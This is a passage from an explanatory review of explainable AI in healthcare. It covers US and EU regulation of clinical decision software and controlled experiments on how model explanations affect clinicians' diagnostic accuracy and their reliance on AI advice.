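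*Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) tested interpretable models on microscope slides of tissue. Its main model reached an average AUC of 0.90, against 0.96 for an opaque network. The paper describes this drop as small, but a pathologist might not, because the share of positive-negative pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 4% to 10%. A version with a concept bottleneck came within three points of the opaque network but needed recalibrating before use with a fixed threshold.

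None of these comparisons involves driving, where a system has to track many moving objects, not just label a picture. A basic task in driving is segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to each object. *Deep Prototype Learning* found that 17 of 22 medical studies on classification offered explanations based on parts or past cases, but none of the 27 on segmentation did. Rudin's advice is therefore a sensible default for a sepsis score or a fraud model, where a hospital or bank can train both kinds of model and measure the difference. For scans, the answer varies by task, and for driving, the claim that a readable model could do as well remains unproven.

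## What medicine requires an AI system to explain

Neither American device law nor the European Union's AI Act requires hospitals to use an interpretable model. Both mostly require general documentation that is the same for every patient, such as a description of the training data or test results. They require much less explanation of individual results, such as why one patient's score jumped.

### The American test: can the clinician check the reasons?

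In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat disease can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out four criteria that exempt software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitors.
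- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is a condition for exemption from device regulation, not a general duty to explain. Developers must meet the rules for devices unless they give clinicians enough information to check the software's recommendations, in which case they can avoid those rules. Software that advises patients or their families never qualifies, however clear its explanations are. A network that reads X-rays doesn't qualify either, even with a heat map added.

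The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version with another on 29 January. The FDA recommends four kinds of information for meeting the fourth criterion, though the guidance is not binding and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. Three kinds describe the software in general: its intended users and patients, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested it. The account should describe the data and the results of clinical studies, even if the software is proprietary. The fourth kind covers relevant facts about the individual patient and any missing or unexpected values. The FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example which criteria in a guideline the patient met.

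One example in the guidance is a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor which inputs it used, how the developer selected the studies, how strong each study is and which ones most closely match the patient. The doctor can look up those studies and disagree with the ranking. Another program compares the daily step count of a patient who has chronic lung disease with those of similar people in its database. Because this comparison uses other people's records, it could reveal something about them if the group is very small.

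None of the four recommendations involves an attribution or a test of faithfulness. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said that software using a large language model may qualify if it gives clinicians enough to review the basis for its recommendations. But a language model's explanation of another model's score can be plausible and still unfaithful. Deoras also said the FDA has no specific recommendations on which usability tests would show that clinicians can carry out the review. Developers therefore have a lot of freedom to decide whether their explanations are good enough, although the FDA can ask for evidence if it has doubts.

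### Why a sepsis alarm does not qualify

The FDA considers an explanation inadequate when the clinician has no time to check it. It warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Under its guidance, software that sounds an alarm when it detects sepsis or a stroke is therefore a medical device, even if it uses only information from the patient's record.

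The 2026 revision relaxed the rules for less urgent software. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This can cover a single risk score, such as a patient's long-term risk of heart disease. A score that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours would not qualify, although Deoras said some other 24-hour predictions might.

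For devices, the FDA published separate transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024. They encourage makers of machine-learning devices to tell users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limits, and about its logic when available. These principles are voluntary too, and the condition on logic allows for models whose workings nobody can interpret.

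### The disclosure rule that the United States is dropping

Another American rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software, and hospitals rely on certification to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to provide 31 facts about it, often called a model card. The blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) lists some of them: who built and funded the tool, its intended patients and known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer will monitor it.

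HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says users must be able to read these facts in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the aim was to help users judge for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and safe. The facts describe the tool in general and do not explain any patient's score.

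In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the model-card requirement. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the office had wanted to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but that the final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 and revises seven. The rule still removes the model-card requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule for Congress, gives 28 December 2026 as the rule's main effective date, so the model-card requirement formally remains in force until then.

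ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Other commenters said the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose tools and check their safety. This answers ONC's first point well, because a purchasing committee may need the cards even if nurses rarely open them during a shift.

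Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The post says the discrimination rule will be the only federal minimum for tools outside FDA review. That is slightly too pessimistic, because a developer that relies on the fourth criterion must still let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA's suggestions overlap with the model card. But the FDA does not review exempt software before sale, so the hospital may be the first outsider to check what the developer provides.

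### Europe's two sets of rules

In the EU, AI software for diagnosis or treatment must follow the medical device regulation, which requires manufacturers to supply instructions covering the device's purpose, performance, risks and limits. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, lawmakers settled in May 2026 that these include AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them. This applies only to devices that need an outside assessment before sale, but most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs one.

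Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable". On this wording, a manufacturer must document an explanation feature if the system has one, but Article 13 does not clearly require the system to explain every output.

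Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets the people in charge of the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. This is more relevant to a single decision, since a doctor cannot sensibly override a score without some idea of what it means. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid but leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer. A warning that blood samples are missing could help oversight more than a ranked list of inputs.

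Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Parliament gives the new start dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The second group includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital may need to know which category a tool belongs to. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period under which a tool already on the market can stay exempt from the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design.

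The amendments kept the two sets of rules separate. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, they fully exempted machinery from the direct application of the AI Act, but not medical devices. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, got the later date it had asked for, but its members will still have to meet the requirements of both laws in parallel. To limit duplication, the AI Act lets manufacturers keep one set of technical documents and have the same outside body check compliance with both laws.

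### Which duties concern one patient

The American and European rules have a similar balance, with a lot of detail about the system and little about the individual output.

| Rule | The system in general | One patient's output | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | Purpose, inputs, development, test results | Patient's relevant facts, missing data, how the logic applied | Condition for exemption; details not binding |
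| FDA's transparency principles | Purpose, development, performance, limits | Logic, when available | Voluntary |
| US model-card rule | 31 facts about the tool | None | Ends on 28 December 2026 |
| EU device regulation | Purpose, performance, risks, limits | No general duty to give the model's reasons | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Accuracy, risks, performance for groups | Help with interpretation, where applicable | Applies to devices from 2 August 2028 |
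| AI Act, Article 14 | Understanding of limits and automation bias | Ability to interpret and override | Applies to devices from 2 August 2028 |

The middle column matters for confidentiality because information about the system can usually take the form of totals and averages. A manufacturer can report that it trained a model on 250,000 hospital visits without revealing anything about any single visit. An explanation of one patient's output has to use that patient's record and may use other people's records too. The firmest legal requirements currently cover information about the system, which is easier to disclose safely.

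### What clinicians ask for

Interviews suggest that clinicians want to know how to act on an output more than how the model computed it. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians stressed how to use an output in their normal work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians' needs also varied with their role and setting. Some had tried out AI tools to learn how they behaved, and reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors.

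This was a small group in one country, but earlier work had similar findings. For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths, limitations and design goals before they used it. They compared this to what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions, such as who tends to be cautious. A pathologist who knows that a model was tuned to miss as few cancers as possible will interpret its positive results differently.

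Clinicians still want reasons for single outputs. The nurses and doctors Silvestri and colleagues interviewed about sepsis asked which variables drive a prediction. In *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni and colleagues found that intensive care and emergency department staff wanted similar information, and also wanted to know when a model is likely to perform poorly. Clinicians can compare a list of variables with the patient in front of them.

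These findings also help explain why clinicians rarely opened model cards during care. The cards contained much of the general information Cai's pathologists had wanted, but it is best read during training on a new tool. At the bedside, a nurse has more use for a short warning, such as "not tested on patients under 18" or "no lactate result for 12 hours", and a suggested next step. The FDA's revised guidance similarly recommends that developers put the information most relevant to decisions first and provide further detail on request.

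### The case for validation instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that hospitals should not require explanations of individual outputs. They recommend thorough validation, which means testing a model on patients it was not trained on, including patients at other hospitals.

Their argument starts with the gap between what an explanation shows and what a doctor concludes from it. A heat map on a chest X-ray, for instance, shows which areas influenced the network's output but not which features in those areas mattered. The doctor has to infer the features, and people tend to assume that the model used the same ones they would have used. The explanation can also be wrong, so a doctor who uses it to check a doubtful output has to judge both, usually without knowing how often the explanation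 method fails.

Ghassemi and colleagues compare AI models with drugs. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, although scientists only partly understand how it works, because there is good evidence that it is effective and reasonably safe. On this view, a doctor can reasonably use an opaque model that has passed equally careful tests. They accept that developers and auditors can use explanation methods to look for faults across many cases, but they object to using them to justify a decision about one patient.

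Research on faithfulness since 2021 has mostly strengthened this argument. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that common attribution methods can be no better than guessing at whether a higher value would raise the risk, which a doctor might naturally ask. Validation has also found problems that matter in practice. For example, the 2026 study of Epic's updated sepsis model by Wong and colleagues measured how many of the patients above the alert threshold actually had sepsis, which a list of the top reasons for one alert could not show.

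### What an average leaves out

Validation measures a model's accuracy across groups of patients, but a clinician has to judge one patient and answer for the decision. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 test patients. If 50 of them were on dialysis and it was right for only 30 of those, its accuracy was 60% for dialysis patients and about 92% for everyone else. The overall figure of 90% would badly mislead a doctor treating a dialysis patient.

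Testing the model on each group of patients separately helps, but the groups soon become small. A hospital might find only 20 test patients who are on dialysis, over 80 and recovering from surgery. If the model was right about 18 of them, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Every patient also belongs to many such groups, and the doctor has no obvious way to choose between them.

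The doctor may also have information that the model lacks. Suppose the patient in the made-up sepsis example, whose score of 4.10 set off the alarm, has just had a seizure, which can raise lactate without any infection. With an average lactate, the score would be 3.35, too low for an alarm. If the screen shows that lactate raised the score enough to set off the alarm, the doctor can recognize that the seizure may be the cause, which even a perfect validation study could not reveal about this patient.

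Knowing the inputs also helps a doctor avoid counting the same evidence twice. A doctor who already suspects sepsis because of a fast heart rate might take a high score as a second opinion. If the score is high mainly because of the heart rate, it adds little new evidence. The comparison with paracetamol is weaker here, since a doctor doesn't have to combine the drug's mechanism with a separate judgement about the same facts.

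These points support a narrower requirement than always supplying attributions. To deal with the seizure, the hospital needs to show which values went into the score, mark any that are missing or old, and let the doctor change one and run the model again. This information can be accurate even when the model is opaque, because the software only reports the model's inputs and outputs. The doctor still has to decide which value to change, which is difficult for a model with hundreds of inputs and harder for an X-ray. An attribution would help with that choice if it were faithful, but otherwise it could lead the doctor to the wrong value.

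### What would change either side's mind

The argument for validation depends on explanations being unreliable or unhelpful for individual decisions, so trials showing otherwise would weaken it. The most useful trial would give two groups of clinicians the same model, show explanations to only one group, and count each group's wrong decisions. It would need enough cases where the model is wrong, because an explanation that merely makes clinicians agree with the model would seem helpful whenever the model is right. The explanations would also have to pass faithfulness tests on the same kind of data.

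People who want explanations should accept evidence that clinicians can spot bad outputs just as well without them. A hospital could give staff accuracy figures for relevant patient groups, warnings about missing data and a way to rerun the model. It could then compare their decisions with those of colleagues who have the same tools but also see attributions. If the attributions made no difference, it would be hard to justify requiring them, especially if they disclosed more about patients.

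Hospitals can now collect simpler evidence by recording how often staff overrule a tool and what happens next. Nonalgorithmic describes a pilot in which AI helps Medicare decide whether to approve payment for treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinical staff raised the figure to 84%, which means staff approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This is not an error rate, since the software may be designed to pass difficult cases to a person, and payment decisions differ from diagnoses. But the public learned how much human review mattered only because someone kept records. A record of overruled sepsis alerts, with the patients' later diagnoses, would show a hospital where its own model fails.

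## What clinicians do when they are shown explanations

Several research teams have run experiments similar to the trial that could settle the argument between validation and explanation. They show clinicians a scan or a short written case (a vignette) and a model's output, with or without an explanation. In most of these experiments, correct output improves clinicians' accuracy and wrong output reduces it. Explanations often add a few points of accuracy, but there is little evidence that they help clinicians notice when the model is wrong.

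### Separating the explanation from the advice

When clinicians are randomly assigned to see a model's output with or without an explanation, any difference in accuracy beyond chance is due to the explanation. Many studies instead compare output plus an explanation with no output at all, so their results include the benefit of the output itself, which can be large. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, and a model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days before they saw any explanation.

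*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so it could not measure overreliance, which is following the model's output when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting the output when it is right.

Suppose doctors answer a yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans, and the model is right on 80. When they see only the model's answers, they follow 85% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so they get 68 + 14 = 82 scans right. Adding a persuasive explanation raises those rates to 95% and 50%, so they get 76 + 10 = 86 right. Their accuracy rises by four percentage points even though they catch only 10 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 14. If the model were right on only 60 scans, the same change in rates would lower their score from 79 to 77. An average gain is therefore weak evidence that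 an explanation helps people judge the advice. Better evidence would be that doctors reject fewer right answers without following more wrong ones, or follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

Some studies also measure calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. This matters because a doctor who is wrong but unsure may order another test.

### Heat maps and a biased model

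*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heat maps on 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. For each case, the clinicians saw the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient whose lungs were failing, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with a model's output, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

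The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost with the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fits the data) from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have done nothing or helped by a worthwhile amount, but even the upper end of the range is well short of the 11.3-point loss.

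The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated anyone aged 80 or over as being at high risk of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The maps were faithful to the model's use of age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Catching the error was demanding because a clinician trying to work out why a patient couldn't breathe also had to notice that the coloured areas were bone, realise that bone indicates age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut.

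The kind of explanation also makes a difference. In 2022, 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right on six and wrong on two. Some saw boxes around the areas that supported the suggested diagnosis, and others saw a typical X-ray of the same disease. When the advice was right, doctors shown boxes gave the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of cases, and those shown typical X-rays did so in 85.3%. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few cases.

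The doctors with boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Part of their advantage may have come from agreeing more readily, which helps when the advice is mostly right. The experiment did not compare boxes with the output alone, because every doctor saw an explanation. The AI tool was also imaginary, and radiologists drew the boxes by hand, so the explanations may have been better than a real model would produce.

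### Written explanations for patients and family doctors

Readers have to work out what a coloured patch means, whereas a sentence such as "the border is irregular" names the feature. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written explanations with other kinds in one experiment with lay people and another with doctors. Ghassemi, a co-author, had argued in 2021 against explaining individual outputs.

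In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The model was right on exactly ten of the 12. One group saw only its output and stated confidence. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar photographs with the same label, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

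| What people saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the model was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations mainly make people more willing to follow the model. Written explanations did better overall because the model was right five times out of six. If the same effects held for a less accurate model, written explanations would do better than the output alone only if that model was right more than about 58% of the time. The extra harm from written explanations when the model was wrong was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

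The quality of the explanations made surprisingly little difference. Three dermatologists rated all of them, and when the model was right, lay people benefited more from poor written explanations than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar photographs. When the model was wrong, the written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy. In one case the model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V described the mole's uneven shape as a sign of cancer. A lay person probably couldn't have disputed that description, though a dermatologist might have.

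In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options or any information about the patient. Their first answer was right in only 11.5% of cases without help, and the model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the output alone, at about 25.8 points, and smallest with the written explanation, at 17.7.

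Zewe's MIT news report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports as a finding that clinicians did best with only the model's prediction. The preprint doesn't support that. The 8.1-point gap has a confidence interval from −20.7 to +4.4 and a p-value of 0.268, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 under a new title. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, repeats the figures of about 13% and 21% for lay people but doesn't mention that doctors did better without explanations.

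Doctors' accuracy hardly changed when the model was wrong, and both news reports emphasise this as resistance to wrong advice. But the doctors may have had little accuracy to lose, since a doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway can adopt the model's wrong answer without scoring lower. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. The share who were right only when the model was right was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors, with an interval from 0.4 to 13.0. That supports the idea that experience protects people from wrong advice, but the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The measure is also rough, because it counts people who simply found the two or three relevant cases too hard as having deferred to the model.

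Written explanations did have one benefit for the doctors, whose confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy than it had without AI (0.49 compared with 0.08).

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

A 2026 experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others got one of three kinds of advice from the language model GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

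Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone (interval 5.3 to 19.2). They scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). Neither the diagnosis alone nor the list was significantly better than no help.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's mistakes, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice only partly support this. The ranges below cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations.

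| Advice | Followed when the diagnosis was right | Followed when the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five (top answer) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists did much better with the reasoning than with the list. The list seems to have drawn them towards its top answer, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis, but they did better overall because they received more correct advice and followed it more often.

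Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, which complicates the result. It was right on 80% of the cases with reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Radiologists got about 90% of cases right when the advice was right, so the extra five percentage points of correct advice could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. They would account for less if radiologists often got those cases right despite wrong advice.

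Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. The reasoning still had a significant advantage over the bare diagnosis when they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, but not when they kept only the cases where the advice was right in all three forms or wrong in all three. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. The second check is a cleaner comparison, but it leaves fewer cases and drops the ones where the form of the advice might matter most. In a separate analysis that accounted for the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the bare diagnosis was also not significant (p = 0.081).

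### Why the two results are compatible

A true benefit of two or three points from text explanations would fit both 2026 papers, even though one can be summarized as finding that doctors do best without explanations and the other as finding that explanations help. Compared with showing the output alone, the effect of adding text lies between −20.7 and +4.4 points for Xu's primary care doctors and between +0.3 and +14.2 points for Spitzer's radiologists.

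The two experiments also need not show the same effect, because their participants and explanations differed. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience, were working in their own field, and could compare each step of the reasoning with the scan. The primary care doctors averaged six years in practice and were trying to identify skin diseases that they mostly could not name unaided. In Xu's experiments, GPT-4V had to justify an answer that a separate model had already given, even if that answer was wrong, whereas in Spitzer's the language model worked towards its own diagnosis.

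Neither kind of text was necessarily faithful, since language models often leave out what determined their answers. This may matter less to a radiologist than to an auditor. If the text mentions an enlarged lymph node, the radiologist can look for it on the scan, and it is useful evidence about the patient whether or not the model relied on it. A lay reader who can't check such claims has to take them on trust.

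Both experiments used versions of GPT-4, which newer models outperform. Better models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may also be harder to detect.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) found that participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct AI advice than by accepting wrong advice, although most of the concern about explanations is that people will trust a model too much. The 125 participants, who included radiologists, other doctors and trainees from ten countries, looked for bleeding in the brain on 50 CT scans. They each read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the model's answer, and with the answer plus annotations on the scan. The annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice, especially on difficult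 scans with bleeding.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* that appears to be the published version, since it has the same design and number of participants. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 (interval 1.49 to 2.28). A reader who gets 80% of scans right alone would get about 88% right with this advice. The figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the answer itself and doesn't show how much the annotations added, despite the headline. It also covers only correct advice.

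Readers didn't get significantly faster. With correct, annotated advice, they took 1.8 seconds less per scan than when working alone, with an interval from 3.8 seconds faster to 0.2 seconds slower. AI that explains its advice may therefore do less than a hospital hopes to clear a backlog of scans.

Whether underreliance or overreliance does more harm depends partly on how often the model is right. The model in this trial was right on 40 of 50 scans. A reader who rejects 10% of the right answers makes four mistakes, and one who accepts 30% of the wrong answers makes three. If the model were right on only 30 scans, the first reader would make three mistakes and the second would make six. The harm also depends on the type of mistake, since missing a bleed is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan.

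Medical professionals also underrely on AI outside brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations with more than 300 of them in six diagnostic settings, including knee MRI, heart traces and endoscopy. AI advice improved their accuracy by only two points on average, and ignoring good advice was a more common and more serious problem than following bad advice. In Spitzer's experiment, too, GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, including those who saw its advice.

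### Deciding before or after seeing the output

The professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* gave their own answer before they saw the model's. Many researchers recommend this order because it makes people think for themselves. It may also make them reluctant to change their minds, which could explain the underreliance. But everyone in the study answered first, so the study can't show that the order was the cause.

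Xu and colleagues compared the two orders. Half of their participants answered alone and then again with AI. The other half answered with AI and then reconsidered with its output hidden. Final accuracy differed between the orders by 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for doctors, and neither difference was significant.

More people seemed to defer to the model when they saw its output first. Among lay people, the share who were right only when the model was right rose by an average of 8.4 points, but this was not significant after adjusting for their backgrounds. The largest rise, 19 points, was among doctors who got written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in doctors' resistance to bad advice. But the 153 doctors were divided into eight groups of about 19, so a rise of 19 points is roughly four people.

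Other research favours showing the advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions significantly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. The two views are compatible because early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. The best order therefore depends on how often the model is right compared with the doctor.

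Whether or not it improves accuracy, asking doctors for their own answer before showing them the system's output creates a record that a hospital can later compare with the patient's final diagnosis. The extra step would take too long for some urgent alerts, such as a sepsis alarm, where a nurse would first have to form an opinion about a patient nobody had suspected of having sepsis.

### Small average gains that hide individual losses

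No experiment covers all these questions, and the results of different experiments are difficult to combine because the tasks, explanations and measures differ. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with a model's prediction, and adding a gradient-based heat map raised it only to 88.5%.

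Other trials have found larger gains. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. The group given explained AI advice had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for the group given unexplained advice. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased scans flagged and the share of healthy scans cleared. Both groups flagged 90.4% of the diseased scans, so the gain must have come from fewer false alarms on healthy scans, where the figures imply that accuracy rose from about 68% to 77%.

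*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a smaller gain for 76 dermatologists, from 79.9% with plain AI to 82.7% with explanations.

The table shows what each explanation added to the output alone.

| Experiment | Readers | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | +1.5 |
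| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Hospital clinicians | Heat map | +2.3, not significant |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Neurosurgeons | Heat map | +0.8, not significant |
| *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* | Radiologists | Explained advice | +4.7 |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | Dermatologists | Dermatological reasons | +2.8 |
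| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Written explanation | +2.9, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care doctors | Written explanation | −8.1, not significant |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | +7.2, partly from better advice |

Most of the changes are positive and small. A hospital would be unwise to average them, because they depend on how often the model was wrong, which the researchers chose. Studies that find a benefit may also be easier to publish.

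Averages also hide differences between people. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of this is chance, since anyone's score varies from one set of images to the next. But Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI assistance in general also improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. A hospital can't assume that a tool that helps on average will help each member of its staff.

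Asking clinicians which explanations they like is a poor way to choose between them. The 220 doctors who read chest X-rays rated the advice about equally useful whether it came with boxes or typical X-rays, although boxes improved their accuracy when the advice was right. Spitzer's radiologists also rated the three kinds of advice as similarly helpful. Trust is also a poor measure, because more trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased both trust and confidence, and *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that they increased trust in four of seven imaging studies.

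Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't show that people used the content of an explanation. They might feel reassured just because there is one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to check. The researchers shuffled the reasons for a recommended insulin dose, so that each input appeared with the wrong contribution, and asked experts to check that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be plausible. They gave these explanations to doctors without warning them. If doctors respond to shuffled reasons as they do to real ones, the content isn't affecting their decisions. More trials could include a group that sees shuffled explanations at little extra cost.

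### Showing how reliable the model is

A hospital could show clinicians how far to trust an output instead of explaining it. Xu and colleagues recommend showing lay users how uncertain the model is in each case. In the Columbia account, Xu says a health AI should sometimes tell people not to rely heavily on its answer.

Many tools already display the model's confidence, but this can be high when the model is wrong, and people respond to the number even when it is meaningless. In the chest X-ray experiment, the stated confidence was a random figure between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, doctors who were not radiologists did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the figure was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low.

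A measured track record would be more informative. For example, the software could find the 50 past patients most similar to the current one and show that the model was right about 35 of them. This is a count of actual results, so it can't misrepresent the model's reasoning as an attribution can. It also addresses the nurse's main question, whether to act on the alert. A warning that the model often fails on similar patients could have helped Jabbour's clinicians more than a heat map highlighting a patient's collarbones.

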